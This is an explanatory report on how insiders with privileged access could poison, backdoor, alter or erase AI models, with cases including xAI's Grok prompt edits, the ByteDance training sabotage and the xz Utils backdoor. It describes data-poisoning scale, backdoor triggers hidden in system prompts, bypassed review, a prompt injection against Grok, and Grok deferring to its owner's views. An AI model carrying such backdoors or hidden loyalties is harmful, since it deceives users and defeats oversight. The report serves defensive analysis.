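# Insider Risk to AI Systems: How One Person with Privileged Access Could Alter or Erase a Model, and the Safeguards Proposed

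## What one person with access can change or erase in an AI system

An AI model is stored as a set of files. The most important ones hold its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Some of the people who produce these files can also copy, edit, replace or delete them. Insider risk is the security term for potential harm from someone the organisation has given access. In AI, the subject covers what an engineer, a contractor, the sole maintainer of an open project or a chief executive could do to a model without others noticing, and which safeguards would prevent or detect it.

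*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. A repair technician and an engineer who left last year both count. Most insiders could do little to a model. Those who could do more have privileged access, meaning account rights that allow them to change or delete what ordinary staff can only read or use. The General Services Administration's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), which advises US federal agencies, includes in this group both system administrators and the managers who approve other people's access. In a software project or model repository, the maintainer has a comparable role and decides which changes to accept.

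### Theft, alteration and erasure

Information security aims to protect confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data or systems), and availability (data and systems work when people need them). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of a threat to each: stealing a model's weights, planting a backdoor in the model (behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present), and knocking out the data centre with a flood of traffic.

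If someone steals a copy of a model, the developer still has the original, users get the same answers as before, and the damage depends on what the thief does with the copy. An altered model still runs and replies, but it is no longer the one that colleagues tested. Erasure leaves nothing to run. A defence against one of these harms may be useless against another, or may even make it more likely. Limits on copying weights out of the building do not stop an engineer from editing training data, and a backup that protects against deletion is one more copy that could be stolen. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also treats sabotage of a developer's research and theft of its weights as separate outcomes.

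Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention, because outages cost companies money and so give them a reason to protect availability. That financial incentive applies to models that customers are using. When OpenAI lost one of its three production clusters, with no insider involved, most requests to customers' fine-tuned versions of its Davinci model failed for 12 hours, and the company had to explain the outage. But developers also keep retired models and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Customers wouldn't complain about a missing checkpoint, so developers don't have the same financial incentive to protect it.

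### From the first data to the last copy

The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) divides the life of an AI system into five phases, from design to end of life, and different people have privileged access in each. SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights, is a convenient example of the early phases because its developer, Hugging Face, documented much of what went wrong.

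The model's training data came to about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public web text, code and mathematics. Hugging Face notes in its transparency report on the model that the curators of the component datasets processed the data. So the people who could add, drop or alter text at this stage included data engineers at the company, curators elsewhere and, to a degree, anyone who publishes a web page. Users don't see any of this, and the data is too large for a colleague to read in full.

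Developers filter training data automatically, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good the filter would have to be. They start from an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens, to give models of up to 13 billion weights a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, an attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. This calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment, which the experiment did not test. An insider who can edit the filter, or the data after filtering, does not have to get the poison past the filter at all.

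The next stage is pre-training, the long run in which the model learns to predict text. During this run, a training engineer or whoever is on call can typically change the code, the settings or the mix of data, restart from an earlier checkpoint, or delete checkpoints. Meta's OPT-175B, for example, trained on roughly a thousand processors for 63 calendar days around the end of 2021. On-call engineers kept the run going, and Meta later published their 114-page logbook, as Lockwood records.

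Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes an accident that suggests colleagues could miss a harmful change at first. SmolLM3 trained smoothly for two days, and nothing in the logs looked wrong. At around one trillion tokens, tests showed that it was doing worse than the company's previous model had at the same point, although that model was little more than half the size. The code split SmolLM3 across two processors and had used the same seed to generate the random starting numbers for both parts. Training loss, the running measure of the model's prediction errors, had been falling all along, and the team caught the fault only because it had kept the older model's checkpoints and could compare the two. The team fixed the fault with a couple of lines of code and restarted the run.

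The fault in that case was about the easiest kind to catch, because nobody was hiding anything and it worsened the model's performance overall. Crude damage to the weights is also easy to catch, because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, random noise in the weights makes the loss jump visibly away from its logged curve. Neither check would have caught a change that didn't affect the scores.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, preference ratings and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Hugging Face's first mixture of example conversations for teaching SmolLM3 how to behave held 96,555 items and 76 million tokens, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the pre-training text. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that tampering with it generally takes an insider. They also think companies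 likely vet it less strictly than web data, though they have not measured this. At Hugging Face, a bug in the data-processing code deleted every system message (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) from the training examples. Test scores did not reveal the bug, and the team found it by chatting with the model.

By altering a model's tests, the people who run them can change what everyone else believes about the model without changing the model itself. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists evaluations and AI-based graders among the things a rogue employee could corrupt, along with training code and machine-written training data. Tests can also be finished late. Hugging Face's engineers admit that they rushed into training before many of their tests existed, and that one test of long-document reading was ready only days before release.

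At release, the main risk comes from anyone who can write to the storage from which the servers load the weights, because that person could replace the model that colleagues approved with a different one. Users of a chat service see only its replies, so they could not check the weights file themselves, whereas anyone can download an open model like SmolLM3 and compare copies.

A deployed model also receives a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, before the user's text. A product engineer with the right account can rewrite those instructions without retraining the model, and the new version can apply from every user's next message. Users may notice strange answers, as they did in 2025 after an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, but they usually cannot read the instructions that cause them. Banerjee and Aarne add that a rewritten prompt could contain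 the trigger for a backdoor that someone planted months earlier.

Each later update repeats the earlier stages, and the same people have the same powers each time. AI News reports that the ETSI standard requires system operators to check their logs for gradual changes in behaviour that might indicate a breach. An alteration can also carry over to later models, because developers increasingly use one model to write training data for the next. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on its hidden loyalties this way.

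Finally, the developer retires the model, and storage administrators or data custodians archive or delete it. According to AI News, the ETSI standard involves data custodians at this stage so that no data or configuration details leak from discarded hardware or forgotten cloud storage. An insider can also delete what others meant to keep. One of the General Services Administration's examples of an accidental insider is someone who erases all data with a single command. Users notice within minutes if the deleted model is in service, but the loss of an old checkpoint may go unnoticed for years. That loss may also remove the means of catching other changes. Without the previous model's checkpoints, Hugging Face would have had far less reason to suspect a problem with SmolLM3.

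### Mistakes, shortcuts, sabotage and orders

If a model's odd behavior is traced to one altered file, investigators cannot tell from that file which of several quite different things happened.

The change may have been an honest mistake, like the deleted system messages, or something an engineer did in good faith and showed to nobody. This can easily happen during long training runs, when a machine fails at night and somebody patches it because the reserved processors cost money by the hour. The General Services Administration calls people "complacent" if they, for instance, create accounts and grant privileges without the required approval. They mean no harm, though they may well know the rule exists.

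A saboteur intends the damage and has a reason to hide it, for example by editing the audit logs. An intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, allegedly interfered with a model's training by changing its code. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites the incident as a sign of how much even a junior insider could do.

A secret order from the top is harder to fit into the usual categories because it may not require anyone to exceed their permissions. The engineer may be authorised to make the change, and the executive who wants it has authority over the people who might object. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. In that case, the wrong is hiding the change from users, the board or other staff, and software that looks for unauthorised actions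 will not detect it. The law is also unsettled. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the US computer-fraud statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access they legitimately hold.

The right remedy depends on these distinctions. According to the research overview *Malicious Insider Threats*, better training and procedures may prevent honest mistakes, and engaging workers more may reduce negligence. Neither would do much to stop a determined saboteur. Requiring a second person to approve each change should catch many mistakes and shortcuts and make sabotage riskier, but it does little if both people report to the executive who ordered the change.

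An outsider who uses an employee's stolen password belongs in none of these groups, although the log will show the employee's name. The General Services Administration calls this account compromise and keeps it separate from insider threat. Stronger login checks can keep out the outsider but not an employee, who, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* points out, starts with valid credentials and knows the systems. Rex Booth, head of security at the software firm SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that once legitimate credentials are in use, it is "incredibly difficult" to distinguish malice from a mistake or a compromised account. SailPoint sells products for this problem, so he has an interest in describing it as hard, but a log entry does record only the account and the action, not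 the motive. When an outside group recruits an employee, CISA calls it a collusive threat.

### A large company and a lone maintainer

How much one person can do depends on who else would have to ignore it. In a large company, separate teams usually collect the data, train the model, test it and put it into service, so another team should see any change one team makes, though people outside the company can inspect almost nothing. A large company also has a security department, and a manager can close an account on the day its owner leaves. Companies do not always do this, and the General Services Administration tells agencies to search for privileges that former employees still hold. CISA revised its guide for employers in 2026, for the first time since 2020, and according to SecureWorld it now covers the risky period around a hostile departure. Banerjee and Aarne see danger both in executives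 who can overrule the checks and in junior researchers who handle data and weights every day and attract little attention.

Outsiders can check the work of an open project. Hugging Face has a team, but it also published how it built *SmolLM3* (2025) from public datasets and training frameworks, so a stranger can search that material for something a colleague missed. Other projects are the work of one person. Pluralis reports in *From Base to Reasoning Model* that one researcher with a single compute node went through all the core stages of post-training in a matter of weeks. Anyone who works like this and also publishes the result is data engineer, trainer, tester and release manager at once. A person working alone cannot use separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive process so that no one performs all of its steps.

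The remaining check is inspection after publication, but a published training recipe does not prove that the published weights came from it. Banerjee and Aarne note that repeating the training does not produce identical results, so a mismatch with the published weights would not show foul play.

When an engineer quits a company, the employer keeps the storage and the accounts, but a lone maintainer who leaves may take the only passwords. Nobody can then correct a fault or withdraw a bad version. If the maintainer hands the project to a volunteer instead, users end up trusting someone they did not choose. A maintainer who turns hostile could publish an altered model under the familiar name or delete the repository. No superior can lock the account, though the hosting platform might. Users would still have the copies they had already downloaded, a protection that customers of a closed service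 lack.

The fact that one person could alter or erase a model does not establish how large the risk is. Assessing the risk also requires knowing whether anyone with such access has done so. The public record can include only cases that were discovered, so it also matters whether colleagues or users would notice a change that someone had tried to hide. The risk also depends on whether the safeguards work against an insider who knows them, and whether developers have put them in place or only promised to.

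## Recorded cases of employees and maintainers altering systems

The best-documented cases of people using their own access to alter a system come from two AI companies and one small open-source project. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed employees for two changes to its chatbot Grok in 2025. ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 over damage to model training. That year, a co-maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux machines, put a backdoor into it. Only the ByteDance case has led to a court ruling. Nearly everything known about the people responsible for the Grok changes, and their motives, comes from xAI.

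### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users noticed a new line in the chatbot's system prompt, which xAI left public, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said that an employee, believing it would help, had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

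So one person could change the model's instructions for every user. Either xAI did not require a second person to approve such a change, or its software did not enforce that requirement. Babuschkin did not say which. He said that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, but not how long it had been live. He also said that Musk was not involved, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture".

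Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because the open prompt had let outsiders catch the problem. He was partly right. Users who read the prompt could quote the exact sentence at fault, but they found it after it had already shaped Grok's answers, and only because the employee had made the change in a place they could read.

The second change came on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok's reply bot on X, the social network that xAI owns, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* cites one user who had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another who had asked about a baseball player's salary. CNBC's reporters got similar answers when they tested the bot.

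Users and journalists noticed within the day. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, as the first to document it. On 16 May xAI said publicly that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had already restored the earlier version.

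Unlike in February, xAI acknowledged that a review process had existed and that whoever made the edit had bypassed it. This is arguably worse than having no process, since colleagues may have relied on a check that one person could skip. xAI did not explain how the person did this. Engadget reports that the company also did not say what happened to those involved.

Outsiders also had less evidence in May than in February, when they could read the cause in the prompt. This time they had to infer it from Grok's answers, many of which X appears to have deleted. A supposed copy of the altered instructions circulated, but it came from Grok's own replies, and a language model can invent such a text. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder thinks this may have been a side effect of the same edit, if the edit told the model to distrust mainstream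 accounts. xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected when the site reported on it.

### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

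xAI kept the promise to publish, at least at first. By 19 May, according to The Decoder, the prompts were on GitHub. Publication has limits, though. A reader has to trust that the text on GitHub is the text that the servers load, and a prompt is only one way of steering a model. In tests from April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or adjustments to the model's output. When someone called for openness about these other controls too, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

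xAI's promise about review is much harder to check. If employees could still bypass review but nobody did, the public couldn't tell that the gap remained.

An incident in July 2025 provides a little more evidence on monitoring, and it is discouraging. Grok's replies on X turned antisemitic, and the bot called itself "MechaHitler". In a public apology, xAI blamed an update to code between X and the model, not a rogue employee this time, and said the problem lasted 16 hours. That is a long time if xAI had already set up its team to catch such problems at any time of day.

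Reports on staffing support this but don't settle it. enikos.gr's *Grok*, a Greek account of a Washington Post investigation, puts xAI's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. That team's job was to prevent grave harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it may have been separate from the promised monitors. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, which relays American reporting from February 2026, quotes a former employee who called safety a dead department at xAI. Neither account covers who can edit the prompt.

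In August 2026, outside users got Grok to post accusations against Musk by writing them in their own profiles and asking the bot to repeat the text. Screenshots spread widely before the posts were removed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that xAI had introduced 24-hour monitoring and additional review, but gives no evidence that either was still operating. There is good evidence that xAI published the prompts in May 2025, but the evidence for the monitoring and review is mainly the company's own statements.

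### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In both prompt cases, xAI admitted that a person had changed something. In July 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 4, users found that the model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering when asked for its opinion on a contested subject, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. This looked like the work of an insider, but xAI said nobody had intended it.

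The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and published the results, including the model's search for posts from Musk's account. The system prompt he obtained from the model contained nothing about Musk's views, and its instruction for controversial questions was to look for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned in training that it was Grok, built by xAI, and that Musk owned xAI, so when asked what "you" think, it searched for Musk's views.

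xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. The model had no opinion of its own to report, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to tell the model that its answers should not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

That explanation is plausible, and Willison had reached it independently, but other causes would have produced the same searches. An engineer could have rewarded agreement with Musk during post-training, on orders or to please him. Somebody could have put an instruction in a place that Willison's method did not reach. Or the raters who scored the model's answers might have preferred those that sounded like Musk, without anyone planning it. Telling a bug from a secret loyalty (a hidden tendency, installed on purpose, to serve one actor's interests) requires training records and internal messages that only the company has.

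The February case was easier to judge because people could read the altered sentence. But they could not tell from it whether the employee had acted alone or followed a quiet request, since the wording would have been the same either way.

### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu joined ByteDance as an intern in 2021 and worked in its commercial technology group, where several teams trained models on shared machines. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and confirmed this publicly on 19 October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. The company accused him of having "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024).

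Rumours had put the damage at more than 8,000 processors and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures exaggerated, according to *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* (Chen, 2024). The company also said the interference had affected one research project but no official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024). It still sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

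Tian denied the accusation at first. An unnamed source inside the company told Southern Metropolis Daily that it went to court because he repeatedly denied it. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), from the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, quotes company insiders as saying that he blamed another intern and complained to the police of slander.

He had founded an AI start-up by the time he gave his account in a podcast on 12 October 2026. He admitted interfering with a colleague's programs and said it was wrong. He denied having blamed anyone else, and said he had gone to the police to find out who was writing about him online. Around the same time, a group of former colleagues circulated a document in which they accused him of far more. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), by the business column 字母榜, compared the podcast and the document with ByteDance's disciplinary notice of November 2024. The three accounts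 differ on almost every important point.

| Account | Period | Target | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's notice | June to July 2024 | A research project's training runs | Discontent with how the team shared out resources |
| Tian Keyu | About five times in roughly ten days | One fellow intern's programs | Stopping a colleague who, he says, was shutting down other people's jobs |
| Former colleagues | March to the end of July 2024 | Two projects, one of them a large video model | A shortage of processors for his own project |

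Tian says he had a chatbot write a small program, which he ran manually to stop or stall the other intern's jobs. The former colleagues allege that he altered shared training software and the weights of one model in ways meant to look like random faults. They say training of the video model broke down every day or two at first, and later could hardly run for three hours at a time. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it day and night.

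If that is accurate, the faults were obvious but their cause was hard to identify, because large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and engineers who see a crash first look for a broken machine or a bad setting. The former colleagues also say that Tian was in the group chat and the meetings where the team discussed each new fault, so he knew what they were about to examine. He has not responded to the document's new allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

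According to the former colleagues, the discovery owed much to luck. On 30 July 2024, someone investigating another failure found strange code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian told the team leader that he had wanted to study the code, and the inquiry stopped there for lack of further evidence. A day later, another colleague found what looked like sabotage tools in Tian's personal folder, and the company's security staff took over.

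Once the team had a reason to check that machine, the login records narrowed the search, but only the files in Tian's folder moved the case forward. Accounts differ on whether the interference had by then lasted ten days, two months, or four to five months. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) concludes that a team sharing code and machines cannot rely on mutual trust for permissions and audits.

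The document also alleges that Tian gave colleagues an image generator to test every day and presented it as his own project's work, when it was an openly available model from elsewhere. Testers had noticed something odd in the pictures but could not explain it. This allegation bears on whether colleagues notice a swapped model, but it is also untested, and ByteDance had not commented on it when 凤凰网科技 published its report.

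The court in Beijing's Haidian district found at first instance that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan. It rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan in damages, which rested on tort (a civil wrong outside contract), and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Bloomberg's reporters saw the ruling and wrote that Tian must also forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern pay plus part of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are in addition to that sum.

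The full judgment is still unpublished, and press reports do not show how much of ByteDance's account the judges accepted. The finding of breach of contract and Tian's own admission establish that an intern interfered with a colleague's work on the company's systems, but they do not establish the five-month campaign. 凤凰网科技 checked the public profiles of three people who vouch for the document and found that two were joint first authors of the video project. Those two are well placed to know what happened, but Tian allegedly ruined their work. Tian has a reason to minimise what he did, because investors have put nearly 30 million dollars into his start-up. ByteDance had a reason to exaggerate the harm, because it wanted large damages from the court, and a reason to play it down, because it wanted the public to believe that its main models were safe.

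### xz Utils and the overstretched maintainer

Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained xz Utils for years as an unpaid hobby when another maintainer added a backdoor to it. No employer could have dismissed that person. The project's compression code is part of most versions of Linux, the operating system that also runs the servers on which developers train and serve AI models.

An account under the name Jia Tan began submitting useful improvements in late 2021. In 2022 other accounts, which hardly anyone has been able to connect to a real person, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let somebody else help. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited his ability to keep up. By early 2023 the project had voluntarily given Jia Tan the power to approve changes, which made Jia Tan a full insider. Jia Tan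 later took over the releases as well.

In February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a hidden backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote server. An essential part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, so volunteers who read the repository would not have seen all of it, and nobody routinely compared the two. Collin was the only other person with the standing to object, and he had handed over the work because he was short of time.

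Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while measuring the performance of something else. He noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to xz. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. Linux distributors went back to older versions within days, and GitHub suspended the repository. The backdoored versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux, so few production servers had them. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

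The attacker spent more than two years gaining access and then had use of it for five weeks. A company can interview applicants and check their references, but Collin could judge the attacker only by the quality of the patches, which was good. Much AI software depends on small projects like this one.

In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported a smaller case in AI software, involving postmark-mcp, a free add-on that let AI assistants send email through a commercial mail service. After publishing fifteen harmless versions, its developer released one with a single new line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The mail service had nothing to do with the add-on, and there was no second maintainer to question the line. The developer deleted the package from the public store after the discovery, but that did not protect people who had already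 installed it. The change was meant to steal information and did not alter any model's weights, but it is an example closer to AI than xz Utils of what a lone maintainer can do to users who accept updates automatically.

### Why the record holds mostly crude changes

A harmful change enters the public record only if someone discovers it and the discovery becomes public. Both steps are more likely in some cases than in others, so the recorded cases differ systematically from the full set. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

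Clumsy alterations are more likely to be discovered. Grok's May answers were noticeable because they appeared under questions about baseball. If the edit had changed only the replies to people who asked about South Africa, many readers would have taken them for the model's ordinary opinion. At ByteDance, the interference was noticeable because training runs kept breaking down. Even the xz backdoor, the work of a patient and skilled person, was discovered because of a half-second delay that a slightly better version might have avoided.

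Outsiders are also more likely to discover changes to systems they can inspect. Users caught the February edit because xAI left the prompt open. If an employee at a company with a secret prompt had added the same line, the public would probably not have found out. xAI's two entries therefore don't show that its staff misbehave more often than its competitors' staff.

For a case to become public, someone must also disclose it. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it only in October, after rumours had spread. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that suing an intern, and for such a large sum, is unusual in China. An employer that finds similar damage and settles the matter privately leaves no court judgment and perhaps no news story.

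No one has measured what share of such changes become public, so the recorded cases do not show how many there have been. Five public cases, for example, would mean ten in total if half of all changes become public, but five hundred if one in a hundred does.

The record also leaves out most successful checks, because a review that stops a bad change usually produces nothing to report. A list of incidents therefore consists almost entirely of failed checks and cannot show how often checks succeed. Some changes blamed on rogue employees may also have been approved by senior staff, since an embarrassed company has an interest in blaming an individual. For both Grok edits, the public has only xAI's word that nobody senior asked for them.

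Even so, the cases show that people without senior posts can alter AI systems. An xAI employee who was still settling in was able to rewrite the instructions of a widely used chatbot, and a ByteDance intern was able to interfere with a colleague's model training. But in every case, someone who was not looking for an insider noticed that something was wrong. None of the cases involved a backdoor in a model's weights, which may mean that no insider has planted one or that nobody has found one.

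## Deletion: recorded cases, backups and promises to keep old models

Deleting an AI model takes up to four steps: removing it from service, deleting the stored weights, deleting the backups, and destroying the keys to any encrypted copies. If an insider only removes the model from service, colleagues can repair the outage. Completing every step may destroy the model permanently, because nobody can repeat a large training run and get exactly the same weights.

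### Which steps staff can undo

When a developer removes a model from service, its servers stop loading the weights, but the files stay in storage. Staff can bring the model back within minutes or hours, even years later if they have kept the software that runs it.

Deleting a model's stored weights often doesn't erase them immediately. On an ordinary disk, deletion removes the file's entry from an index and marks the space as free, so a specialist can sometimes recover the data until something else overwrites it. Recovery is unreliable in a busy data centre, where other jobs soon reuse the space. Many cloud services offer soft deletion, which hides the file but keeps the data for a set time so that an authorised person can restore it. Google's cloud storage keeps deleted data for seven days by default, and customers can extend the period to 90 days.

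After that, recovery depends on backups, which are separate copies of the data. A mirror is a poor substitute because it copies every change to a second site, including deletions. Backup systems also discard old copies on a schedule. Suppose a company keeps each backup for 90 days and an insider deletes a five-year-old checkpoint that nobody opens. Three months later, the last backup containing it expires and the checkpoint is gone, even though the insider never touched the backups.

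Destroying the encryption keys is the quickest way to erase everything at once. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. A model with 141 billion weights takes up about 282 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, but the key may be only 32 bytes long. Without the key, every copy encrypted with it is useless, including the backups. Amazon's key service therefore makes customers wait between seven and 30 days before it destroys a key. An administrator can cancel the request during that time, but afterwards not even Amazon can recover the key.

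### Safeguards against hasty or hostile deletion

Soft deletion works well against mistakes. It works less well against an administrator who can shorten the recovery period or turn the feature off.

A retention lock is stricter, because the storage system blocks deletion of a file before a set date. Amazon offers a weaker version that users with a special permission can override, and a stronger one that prevents everyone, including the account owner, from deleting the file early. The owner can still delete everything by closing the whole account, so the stronger lock protects the weights from an engineer but not completely from an executive who controls the company's contract with Amazon.

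An offline copy sits on a tape or drive that is not connected to any network, so nobody can reach it by remote login, including a former employee whose password still works. But somebody has to look after the copy, and that insider could lose or destroy it. Tapes and drives also wear out, and a company that never tries to restore a model from one may find out too late that it can't.

A waiting period before deletion, like the one Amazon applies to keys, gives other people time to object, but it only helps if they receive and read the alert about the request. Some companies also require a second person to approve a deletion before the wait begins.

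Whichever of these a developer uses, the number of copies matters less than the number of people needed to delete them all. Three copies protect a model no better than one against an insider whose account can delete all three.

### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Two publishers withdrew models in 2024, and both cases show how hard it is to erase a model that has been public for even a few hours. Each publisher had the same power over its repository as a hostile maintainer would have, though neither was a rogue insider.

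Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024 and took it down the same week, a few hours after release according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The team had skipped toxicity testing, Microsoft's required check for abusive or offensive output. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, the team explained that it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process. By then several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it elsewhere.

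The copies survived, and one published by the user alpindale still had 9,808 downloads in a single month when its page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was saved in July 2026. That copy is the largest version, with 141 billion weights, and its page links to a copy of the smallest. The page also describes a middle version with 70 billion weights but links to no copy of it, and outsiders can only preserve a model that somebody has published.

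The withdrawal also affected more than the new release. Hugging Face, which hosted the files, noticed that the author had made all of the WizardLM team's models and datasets private, in both a personal account and Microsoft's. People had been downloading those models more than 100,000 times a month in total, and Hugging Face warned that some demonstrations built on them would fail. It apologised to users and said that it was trying to reach the author and Microsoft, so it does not seem to have known about the change in advance. Only someone with control of the account can make a private repository public again.

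Runway, a New York company, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator that many people still used, from Hugging Face in late August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION, the index of online pictures used to train the model, and had called this version the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still publicly available, and it disappeared days later. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained. The timing fits both a planned deprecation and a response to these concerns, and an outsider could not have told which it was from the missing page.

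Stable Diffusion 1.5 survived too. Comfy-Org hosts an archived copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, which it describes as identical to Runway's upload, with the same hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. The match matters because anyone who re-uploads a deleted model could alter it first. To check the claim, a user needs a record of the original hash from before the deletion, since Runway's own page is gone.

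The deletion caused trouble even though good copies existed. A user named aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* could not work out why the download failed and asked Hugging Face to reset the licence. Someone else then explained that the repository no longer existed and suggested a copy. The developer Dhruv Nair explained that the deletion also affected other people's models, because Diffusers, a widely used program for running image generators, had been looking up Runway's repository to work out how to load them. Those models still loaded for anyone with Runway's files saved on their own machine, but everyone else had to point the program to another copy.

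### Former employees who erased company systems

The clearest cases of malicious deletion come from ordinary business systems. In all three cases below, the person responsible had already lost or left their job.

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh worked on Cisco's platform team from August 2016 to April 2018, which gave him access to the cloud servers behind Webex Teams, Cisco's video meeting and messaging app, according to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*. About five months after he resigned, he got back into Cisco's cloud systems and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines (computers simulated in software), shutting down more than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts for up to two weeks. The US Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco’s Network* (2020) puts the cost at about $1.4 million in staff time and more than $1 million in refunds.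 Ramesh pleaded guilty and admitted acting recklessly, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

NCS, a technology company in Singapore, fired Kandula Nagaraju in October 2022 for poor performance. Court documents describe him as "confused and upset" because he thought he had done good work, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. After his last day, 16 November, he got back into a system that NCS used to test software six times in January 2023, once in February and 13 times in March, according to *Insider threat* (Dissent, 2024). In March he deleted about 180 virtual servers, which cost NCS about 918,000 Singapore dollars (about US$680,000). He had been one of 20 people who looked after the system, which NCS called a "standalone test system", according to *Fired IT employee hacks firm, deletes servers, causes $700K loss* (Minh Nga, 2024). A court sentenced him to two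 years and eight months in jail.

The third case took hours rather than months. In February 2025 Opexus, a contractor that hosts data for more than 45 US government agencies, fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. TechSpot reports that the deletions began within minutes and that Muneeb had wiped about 96 databases within hours. The databases held federal investigation files and records of Freedom of Information Act requests. According to the indictment, as summarised by the US Department of Justice, the brothers also issued commands to stop anyone else from modifying the databases before the deletion, and destroyed evidence. In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of password trafficking, among other charges, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

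In all three cases, the employer could have prevented the damage by closing every route into its systems when the job ended. Opexus would have had to do this before the brothers learned their jobs were ending, or at the same moment. Closing access at departure would not stop a current employee, who is supposed to have it. The cases therefore show the danger of careless departures, but they provide very little evidence of how well a retention lock or an offline copy would hold up against a current employee.

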